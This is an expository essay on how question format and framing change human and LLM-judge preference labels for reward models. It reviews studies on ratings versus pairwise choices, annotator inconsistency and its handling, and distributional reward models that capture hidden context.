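Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two formats in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, respond to about 5,200 instructions. Some annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and others chose the better of two responses or called them equal. Both groups were instructed to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings counted as a tie. They did this for 500 pairs judged by people and about 42,000 judged by the language model GPT-3.5.

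The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, according to the paper's tables (its introduction swaps the figures). Adding up the cells of those tables shows that most of the disagreements involve a tie in only one format:

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in rankings only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
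| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The rate of strict reversals is therefore much lower than the headline figure. But reversals are common among the pairs that had a winner in both formats. The winners differed in 34% of those pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% that coin flips would give. Overall agreement is also close to chance. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would match on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

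To get rankings from GPT-3.5, Bansal and colleagues asked it about every pair of responses twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if its answer changed, not if it judged the responses equally good. Its answer changed in 47% of pairs, so the comparison between formats also includes a strong effect of order.

The human figures do not show how often people contradict themselves, because 13 workers did the ratings and a different 13 did the rankings. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people. To measure those differences, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's rankings with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. The same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% agreement between formats, so by this measure changing the format produced no more disagreement than changing the annotator.

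That comparison may understate the effect of the format. The verdicts in each format combined answers from three people, which should make them more stable than one person's answers. A fairer baseline would compare two groups of three people who used the same format.

In another check, Bansal and colleagues collected 1-to-7 ratings with both responses shown together. The rankings implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings on the same scale in 58% of 500 comparisons. This suggests that seeing the other response affects ratings, as Hsee's account predicts, but without a second round of separate ratings, it is unclear how much of the 58% is ordinary inconsistency.

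Side-by-side comparisons and separate ratings can favor different responses to the same instruction. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One response was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges. The other was a longer story about two people sharing an orange, and it broke several of the rules. Two of the three annotators who saw both responses preferred the story, and one of those two found the short question "kind of boring in comparison". Annotators who rated the responses separately checked them against the instruction, and they gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2.

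One group considered which text was more engaging or made more sense, while the other considered how well each text followed the rules, and neither was careless. But this is only one example, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators favor denser responses when rating and accurate ones when choosing.

### The evaluation can favour the training format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses by Alpaca to each of 553 new instructions. The researchers measured how often these picks beat responses by an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, and compared this win rate with that of a random response by Alpaca. When people were the judges, the gains were:

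| How people judged | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between responses | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating each response | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on rankings had a clear advantage when people ranked the responses and none when people rated them. The 0.7-point lead for ratings in the bottom row is well within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for a win rate based on 553 instructions.

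With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different base model for the reward models, the winner still depended on the format. The model trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated responses, but lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it ranked them. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into rankings before training, so the difference between the training methods does not explain it. The pattern almost disappeared, with gaps of about one point in either direction, when they fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected responses instead of selecting among 64 responses at the end.

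A company that trains and tests in the same format may conclude that this format is better when another test would have shown no advantage.

### The same annotators in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, with two students judging each pair. The same students used both formats. They rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose the better response or neither.

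| Comparison | Same answer | Tie on one side only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same student, two formats | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Students' choices matched their own ratings about as often as two students' answers matched within one format. After correcting for chance, agreement was somewhat higher within a student (0.50) than between students (0.40 for choices and 0.38 for ratings, where 1 is perfect). Because the same students judged the same pairs in both formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things.

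Their design can't confirm this, because nobody used the same format twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators who repeated a comparison in one format gave the same answer 68.0% of the time. If that rate applied to these students, the change of format would account for only about 8 of the 40 points of disagreement. This estimate is rough at best, because the people, responses and answer options differed between the studies. A better study would have some annotators repeat a format and others switch, after the same delay.

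The format also seemed to affect which pairs were contentious. The sets of pairs on which two students differed widely overlapped by only 25% between the two formats. A company that discards contentious pairs, as the HelpSteer researchers did, could therefore get a different dataset depending on the format. But with only two annotators per pair, chance would make the overlap low even if the format made no difference.

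Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are more reliable than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did find an advantage for choices in aesthetic judgments, with annotators' rankings closer to the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings). Some annotators gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items, others to as many as 81%. Closer agreement does not show that choices are less sensitive to framing.

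### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use language models to compare responses, and newer models' preferences also differ between formats. Bansal and colleagues found disagreement of 50% for GPT-4, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported lower rates of 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o on a different set of questions, again counting ties in one format as conflicts. Their data covered all score levels evenly, which probably left fewer close pairs.

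Some of these conflicts come from rounding. On a five-point scale, a judge that would score two responses 3.6 and 4.4 has to give both a 4, although it can still pick a winner when it compares them. When Wang, Song and colleagues used a 100-point scale and averaged over the probabilities the model gave to each score, conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o. This helps with ties that the scale creates, but not with cases where the judge favours different responses in the two formats.

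Forced choices can produce winners where scores show almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of responses only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. They still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often picked a different one when asked again. Single scores aren't stable either. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that at least one rating in five differed from the score the same judge gave most often.

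Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style affects pairwise comparisons and separate scores differently. They took the response that a judge had rejected and had another model rewrite it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of the preferences when the four judges compared responses, but only 9% when they scored them separately.

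Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence that the apparent robustness of scores isn't just a result of their being too coarse to register differences. In another experiment, responses broke one or more of three formatting instructions. After the worse response was made more assertive, the judges' scores still reliably identified the better one, but direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions. This result may not carry over to human annotators, or to qualities such as thoroughness, which are harder to judge from a single response than a broken formatting rule.

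How much these inconsistencies matter depends on what the labels are for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency are often the least important for ranking models, because the responses are so close. A company that only wants to know which of two models is better may be able to ignore many contradictions. Wu's experiment suggests that they matter more for training a reward model, since wrong labels on close pairs did the most damage.

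### Moral judgments under two wordings

Annotators who decide whether a response is harmful often make a moral judgment, and psychologists have found framing effects in moral judgments too. Most studies gave each wording to a different group of participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such studies alone cannot accurately estimate how widespread the effects are.

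They therefore gave the same people both wordings and tested four types of moral framing effect. They conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Their participants were not annotating AI responses.

Combining the two designs can show how many people move each way, which the frame gap alone cannot. If G is the frame gap between groups and I is the share of people who change their answer, then

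share who follow the frame = (I + G) / 2

share who move against it = (I − G) / 2

In the example of 100 annotators, G was 20 points. If 40 of them changed their answer between "keep" and "discard", 30 would have followed the frame and 10 would have moved against it. If only 20 changed, nobody would have moved against it. The share who move against the frame is a rough indication of how much random error there is.

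The formula assumes that people answer the second wording as if they had never seen the first. LeBoeuf and Shafir's results suggest that many repeat their first answer. That makes I too small, so a study that shows the same people both wordings may underestimate how many people the wording influences. Carelessness has the opposite effect, because it makes people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording.

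### What agreement between formats can establish

If ratings and choices favour the same response, the preference probably doesn't depend on whatever differs between the formats, such as whether the annotator could see the alternative. It may still depend on something both formats share.

Suppose one response in each pair is factually correct, and each format identifies it 80% of the time. If the formats fail for unrelated reasons, they agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), and the answer they agree on is correct 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time. If they fail on the same pairs, they agree on every pair, but the shared answer is correct only 80% of the time. Agreement between formats can therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is correct even when the formats agree more often.

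Ratings and choices usually use the same annotators, guidelines and criteria, so an annotator who misreads a criterion can do so in both. Language models can also have the same weakness in both formats. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied models that overrate search results and found that direct comparison did not solve the problem. In nearly a third of comparisons between the best passages and unacceptable ones, the models did not consistently prefer the best passage when the order of the two changed.

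When two question formats give different preferences, the annotator may have no stable preference, but a coarse scale, a mistake or a different reading of the criterion can also cause the disagreement. Companies therefore need to know the cause before they decide how to resolve the contradiction or whether to record a tie.

Researchers have to vary the suspected cause directly to look for a bias that both formats share. If they suspect annotators reward confidence, they can write two versions of a response with the same content, one confident and one plain, and randomly assign annotators to see one or the other alongside the same alternative. If the confident version does better in both ratings and choices, the formats agree because they share the bias.

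## What should be done with answers that contradict each other?

A company that finds contradictions in its preference labels has four main options. It can remove the annotators who contradict themselves, average the answers across the different questions, show people the conflict and let them resolve it, or keep one question and train everyone to answer it the same way.

In the example of 100 annotators, 45 favour B under both questions, 35 favour A under both, and 20 follow the frame. The four responses differ in how they treat those 20. If q is the share of the 20 who end up counting for B, then

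B's share = 0.45 + 0.20q

and B wins if q is above 0.25.

| Response | Value of q | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the frame-followers | 0.56, the same as among the other 80 | 56% |
| Average, with weight w on the "keep" question | w | 45% to 65% |
| Let people resolve the conflict | The share who settle on B | 45% to 65% |
| Use only one question | 1 for "keep", 0 for "discard" | 65% or 45% |

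Removing the 20 people whose answers contradict each other gives the same result as keeping them and assuming that 56% of them prefer B, so it still involves an assumption about what they prefer.

### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks that a company could use to find inconsistent annotators before removing them. An annotator should give the same item a similar score on another occasion, give similar scores to equivalent wordings, and choose the same response when the order of the two responses is reversed. The annotator should also take a coherent position on different items that involve the same value, such as privacy.

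Most preference datasets lack the repeated items that these checks need, so Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms, which have some. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the embeddings to find similar items. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for them differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

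In PRISM, where people scored AI responses, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. A robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs gave a rate of 54.9%. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response to the same prompt. Nearly all the others involved two different responses, which an annotator can reasonably score differently. The larger pool matched items by their prompts, so it probably also includes pairs of different responses.

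Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as careless or confused answers, and one as a real but unsettled view. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could be seen as either balanced or evasive.

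These 44 pairs can't show how often people change their minds, because the researchers selected them for differing by at least 15 points. The classification also relied heavily on content. The researchers had decided that greetings and similar exchanges give people nothing to have a preference about, and they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. The headline inconsistency rate was 35.7% (240 of 673 observations), based on only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. The 240 inconsistent observations include 106 in which, according to the classification in the paper's appendix, the annotator rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, which is the right answer by the researchers' own standard.

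The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words and are a better test of framing:

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineer an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

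For the app, more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating a lot, but they moved in both directions and the average hardly changed. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. The first wording was a request for steps to raise reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second was a request for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher judged these equivalent, but a reader could reasonably find the first more alarming. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how much ratings would have varied without a change of wording. The researchers reworded the request that people judged, not their question about it. A follow-up survey varied some of the questions too, but it had only 15 participants.

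### What removing annotators changes

To estimate the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the prompts into harm themes and calculated, for each annotator and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of their ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median, who were more consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators above it did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent annotators would therefore raise the average harm rating as well as reduce noise.

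But an annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. An annotator who scores every request about weapons near 100 will have a low ratio for that theme. One who gives mild requests 20 and dangerous ones 95 will have a higher ratio and a lower average, even though these ratings may be more informative. The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come partly from how the ratio is calculated.

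Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix instead gives counts of 17 flips when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, and they don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some labels, because panels of five are unstable on close cases. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many flips resulted from removing inconsistent annotators in particular. The researchers say that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

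Reliable filtering also needs many repeated items per person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20, which they expect to raise annotation costs by about 5%. Even with 20, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run would score 70% or lower about one time in five, so a company that required more than 70% would lose many good annotators by chance.

For a somewhat larger budget, they suggest rewording 10% to 15% of the items and showing each annotator only one version of each. This measures how much the wording affects answers to each item, without the risk that someone remembers an earlier answer, but it can't identify inconsistent people.

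### When can consistent people stand in for the rest?

Economists face the same problem when a default changes what people choose. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that one can estimate what consistent people prefer even if nobody answers twice. Their method needs four assumptions:

- The frame does not change what people prefer.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when researchers assign frames at random.
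- People who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose the "keep" question can only push people toward B and the "discard" question only toward A. An annotator who keeps B under the "discard" question has chosen against the frame, so they would also keep B under the other question. That applies to 45% of annotators. For the same reason, the 35% who keep A under the "keep" question are steady supporters of A. Among consistent annotators, B's share is therefore

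0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56

This gives the same 56% as filtering, but a company can calculate it from each person's first answer without identifying which individuals are consistent.

The 56% applies to all 100 annotators only if the 20 frame-followers would split the same way as the others. They may well differ, for example if they follow the frame because they notice both B's strength and its flaw and find the two hard to weigh. If careful thought would lead only 4 of the 20 to prefer B, its true share is 49%, and filtering has wrongly made it the majority choice.

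There is evidence that frame-followers differ from other people. Goldin and Reck applied their method to employees whose companies either enrolled them in a pension plan by default or required them to opt in. Most of the consistent employees preferred to enrol, but those more sensitive to the default tended to prefer enrolment even more strongly. Dropping them would have understated support for the plan. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, although the way Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency may explain part of that.

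Goldin and Reck suggest several ways to learn about the frame-followers. One is to adjust for observable differences between them and the consistent people, such as age or occupation. This works only if no hidden difference affects both a person's preference and their sensitivity to the frame. It also looks unpromising for annotators, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio.

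A second approach is to vary something that makes people more likely to follow the frame without changing what they prefer, such as time pressure. Suppose the company gives some annotators less time, and B's shares become 70% under "keep" and 40% under "discard". By the same reasoning as before, 40% are now steady supporters of B and 30% are steady supporters of A. Out of every 100 annotators, the time pressure has turned 5 supporters of B and 5 supporters of A into frame-followers. If the original 20 frame-followers resemble these 10 new ones, half of them prefer B, and B's true share is 55%. When annotators judge AI responses, though, extra time might change the preference they form as well as how well they express it.

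The safest approach is to report a range. Without any assumption about the 20, B's true share could be from 45% to 65%, so we can't tell from the data which response most annotators prefer.

Even this range depends on the frame pushing everyone in the same direction. Suppose instead that 25 annotators always choose B, 10 always choose A, 35 switch with the frame, and 30 switch against it. B gets 60 votes under "keep" and 55 under "discard". If 45 of the 65 people who switch really prefer A, then 55 of the 100 annotators prefer A, even though B wins under both questions. Goldin and Reck point out this possibility and call it surprising.

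The third assumption also fails if all annotators share a bias, such as mistaking length for quality.

Goldin and Reck define a preference by how well an option serves a person's objectives, so by their definition the 20 have one whether or not their choices reveal it. But if some of them construct a preference only while answering, and would construct a different one under another question, q may have no true value to estimate.

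### Who sets the weights when a company averages?

Averaging uses everyone's labels and doesn't require the company to identify the frame-followers. But giving the "keep" question a weight of w has the same effect as assuming that a share w of the frame-followers prefers B, so equal weights amount to assuming that they are evenly split.

An engineer who merges label files effectively chooses the weights, even if nobody discusses them. If a company has 3,000 labels from an old interface that asked which response to keep and 1,000 from a new one that asked which to discard, then w is 0.75 and B gets 60%. Counting every question equally still requires someone to decide what counts as a separate question. Adding two paraphrases of "keep" to the original pair of questions would also raise w to 0.75 if each paraphrase had the same effect as the original.

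The method of averaging matters too. Suppose B's share is 95% under one question and 40% under another. Averaging the shares gives 67.5%, or a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.73. Averaging the leads from two separately trained reward models gives 1.27, or a share of 78%.

One defensible way to choose weights is to base them on how the company will use the model. The "keep" question is closer to the task if the model has to pick the best of several drafts for a user, while the "discard" question is closer if it has to block unacceptable responses. Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing which response wins, and should report how the result would change with other weights.

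Response times might let researchers estimate the share of frame-followers who prefer B instead of assuming it. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) starts from the finding that people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. It also assumes that two opposite frames distort a truly indifferent person's choice by the same amount.

In the example, that person would choose B under "keep" and A under "discard", taking the same time, t, for both. If the frame affects everyone equally strongly, anyone who chooses B under "keep" in less than t really prefers B, and anyone who chooses A under "discard" in less than t really prefers A. These two groups' shares should add up to 100%, so t is the time at which they do. Suppose that after 40 seconds, 52% of the annotators who saw "keep" have chosen B and 48% of those who saw "discard" have chosen A. These add up to 100%,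 so t is 40 seconds and B's true share is 52%, which means that 7 of the 20 frame-followers prefer B.

Benkert and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech that also included a neutral frame. Their estimate came closer to the neutral result than alternatives such as a simple average over the frames and Goldin and Reck's approach. Unlike the participants in that experiment, annotators of AI responses have response times that also depend on how much text they have to read. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's response time by their time on a simple baseline question, but they warn that this can't correct for problems that differ in complexity or for people who use different decision procedures. If searching for a flaw takes longer than noticing a strength, response times under "keep" and "discard" aren't comparable.

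### Asking people to resolve the conflict

People who give contradictory answers may be able to say which one they stand by. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tested this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. The students first chose between the same investments in several frames. For instance, one screen described a gamble in two stages, and another gave the overall probability of each result.

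When a student's answers conflicted, the next screen showed both, with a question about whether it made sense to choose the same investment in both cases or different ones. The student could then change one answer, both, or neither. Of the 275 students invited to return two to four weeks later, 237 came back and repeated the procedure.

Among those 237, inconsistencies between frames fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the variance of the random error in the students' choices fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in how much risk the students were willing to take.

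The students might have changed their answers because they guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, which Benjamin and colleagues call the central limitation of such procedures. To measure part of this problem, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of those pairs, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't simply changing an answer whenever someone asked, but they may still have inferred that contradictions were mistakes.

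One kind of inconsistency, involving comparisons with what might have happened instead, did not decline at all. A general wish to please the researchers should have reduced it too, unless students found the principle behind it harder to recognise. People may see that their answers differ in these cases and think the difference is justified.

Annotators could go through a similar procedure. They would see on a screen that they kept B under one question and discarded it under the other, and could then explain, revise or leave both answers. This would help most when the questions are clearly equivalent, as they are when an annotator only has to keep one response and discard the other. It would take time, since the students' sessions lasted about an hour. A company would also be tempted to count a revised answer as better just because it is consistent.

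*Framing, Fast and Slow*, by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, gives a reason to resist that temptation. In their experiment, 1,846 people answered both versions of 12 framing problems over two sessions at least 24 hours apart. One problem said either that a man gets 80% of his calories from foods other than dessert or that he gets 20% from desserts, and asked how healthy he is. Some participants saw one version of every problem on each day. Others saw both versions of half the problems together on the first day and both versions of the rest on the second.

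People who saw both versions together were more consistent. But in a separate study on risky choices, Lawson and colleagues varied which version came first on the page, and people who saw the gain version first were more likely to choose the certain option in both. They conclude that people form an impression from the first version and then make their second answer match it. They also tried to speed some people up and slow others down. The slower group was more consistent than the faster one but no better than people who had no instructions about speed, which again suggests that telling annotators to take their time won't help much. These results come from a poster that describes the methods only briefly, so they deserve less weight than those of a full paper.

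Benjamin and colleagues collected a separate answer in each frame before revealing the conflict, so their students had two answers of their own to compare. Many of Lawson's participants, by contrast, saw both versions before answering either. Collecting separate answers may reduce the influence of whichever version comes first, but the fall in inconsistency does not show that it removes that influence.

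If the 20 frame-followers all stood by their first answers, the framing effect would remain, because their final answers would depend on which frame they saw first. To check for this, a company would have to randomise the order of the questions and compare the two groups' final answers. If those answers agree, the company has some evidence that people have settled on a preference that doesn't depend on the order. Annotators should also be able to say that they can't decide, because forcing them to choose produces an answer even when they have no preference.

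### Training people to answer one question

The fourth option is to choose one question and train annotators to answer it the way the learning algorithm assumes they will. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using paths through a grid-shaped map. They first taught people the scoring rules, under which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. People then compared short sections of different paths.

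The algorithm has to assume something about how people make these comparisons. Under the *partial return* model, people tend to prefer the section that earns more points. Under the *regret* model, they tend to prefer the section that gives up fewer of the points the vehicle could still have earned. Both models apply the Bradley-Terry model's logistic function to the difference.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path 1 takes three moves to collect two coins and ends nine moves from the goal. Path 2 goes three moves straight toward the goal.

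| | Points so far | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | −1 | 40 | 4 |
| Path 2 | −3 | 44 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose path 1 about 88% of the time, whereas the regret model predicts they will choose path 2 about 98% of the time. An algorithm based on the wrong model would incorrectly infer what people value. A third model compares the expected final score before and after each section, and it differs from the regret model only when the map involves chance.

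Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model. They displayed the points or the regret for each section, trained people to calculate one of them, or changed only the question. They replaced the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage regret. One follow-up experiment used a new map after training, and another used a map with an element of chance.

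| Intervention | Model | People per group | Answers closer to the model? | Better learned reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the numbers | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new map | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new map | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
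| New question | Partial return | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, map with chance | Expected score | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, map with chance | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The groups were small in all but the first experiment, and the researchers judged the last column by comparing curves, without a statistical test. When they asked which path people would "prefer to start with", to encourage the expected-score model, the answers moved significantly toward regret instead.

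The results suggest that the wording of a question affects which considerations people use. They don't show that labels are more valid when they better fit the model the algorithm assumes. Training people on partial return brought their answers closer to that model but led to a worse reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what an algorithm can learn from partial returns, not to bad answers. After training on regret and a change of map, the answers were no closer to the model, but the learned reward function improved.

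The researchers could notice these differences because they had taught everyone the scoring rules and so knew the correct reward function. They describe their method as changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. That distinction is clear on a map where a coin is worth one point, but much less clear when annotators decide whether a warm response is better than a thorough one. In that case, training annotators how to answer could also teach them what to value, and whether that is acceptable depends on their role.

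A company that trained all 100 annotators to look for flaws might get the same 45% for B however it worded the question, so the frame gap would be zero. But the company could have trained them to look for strengths and got 65%, so B's success would now depend on the choice of training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate datasets with different questions and interpreting each with its own model. In their example, winning a lottery is better than losing it when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a bad decision when judged by regret. Both judgments are true, but an algorithm that treated them as answers to the same question would find a contradiction.

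## Can a reward model that represents uncertainty separate framing effects from real disagreement?

A company could keep all contradictory labels and change the reward model, rather than filter, average or reconcile the labels. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number, and the range should be wider when annotators disagree more. Such models are somewhat better than ordinary ones at detecting disagreement. But the range can be equally wide whether people have different values or answered different questions. The model can separate these causes only if the company collected data that distinguishes them.

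### What the reward model never sees

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. That input contains only the prompt and the responses, so hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a passing lapse of judgment, and the criterion the annotator had in mind. A frame is also hidden context unless the company records it and includes it in the input.

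Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The labels therefore train the chatbot to leave the grants out. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is also a voting rule:

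BC(X) = the average of P(X ≻ Y) over all responses Y in the pool

This is the chance that a random annotator prefers X to a random response. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

The proof of a related result contains a useful example with three responses:

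| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Average share won against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

X has the highest average value and beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. Y gets only 40% against X but 90% against Z, so it has the highest Borda count. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all three pairs puts Y about 0.15 ahead of X. The model predicts that 54% of annotators will choose Y over X, but 60% choose X.

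Even after a company has fixed its wording, the result also depends on which responses it includes in the pool. If Z made up less than a quarter of the pool, X would come first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that unlimited data does not remove this dependence. They estimated how different political groups value the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, and found that changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions. In half of those cases, shifting about 23% of the comparisons from some options to others was enough. The respondents were answering surveys, not judging AI responses, but the same mathematics applies.

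Borda count is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Its ranking then matches the ranking by average value. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because B has a strength and a flaw that the questions highlight, while A has neither.

No learning method can always recover a response's average value from choices alone. Suppose response S is worth 0 to every annotator. If response T is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest, its average value is 1, so it is better than S. If T is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average value is −1, so it is worse. The annotators split evenly between S and T in both cases, so the labels are identical.

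### From one score to a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two kinds of distributional reward model. In the mean-and-variance model, a network reads a prompt and a response and produces two numbers, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The model assumes that the response's score varies across hidden contexts along a normal curve. To compare A and B, it treats their scores as independent, so the difference is also normal, with mean μB − μA and variance σA² + σB². The chance that B's score is higher is

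P(B over A) = Φ((μB − μA) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Engineers fit the network to the labels as they would a Bradley-Terry model, with this formula in place of the logistic one.

If B's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% will choose B. If B's standard deviation rises to 2, the prediction falls to 69%. A modest majority on a single pair could come from a small difference in means or a large spread, so the model has to learn which from many comparisons. A response with a wide spread beats stronger responses and loses to weaker ones more often than a response with the same mean and a narrower spread. Since most responses appear in few comparisons, the model has to generalise from similar responses.

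The categorical model replaces the normal curve with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the network assigns a probability to each. The chance that B beats A is the total probability of all combinations in which B's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This model can represent two opposed camps by putting half the probability near 0 and half near 1, whereas a normal curve would put most of it in the middle, where neither camp's scores fall.

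To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

An r² of 1 means that the text of the response explains all the variation in scores. Lower values leave more to hidden context.

### Mixing helpful and harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF. Annotators chose the more helpful response in about half of this dataset and the more harmless one in the other half. The criterion was supposed to be hidden context for a model trained on both halves, but the prompts in the two halves were so different that the model could infer it. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

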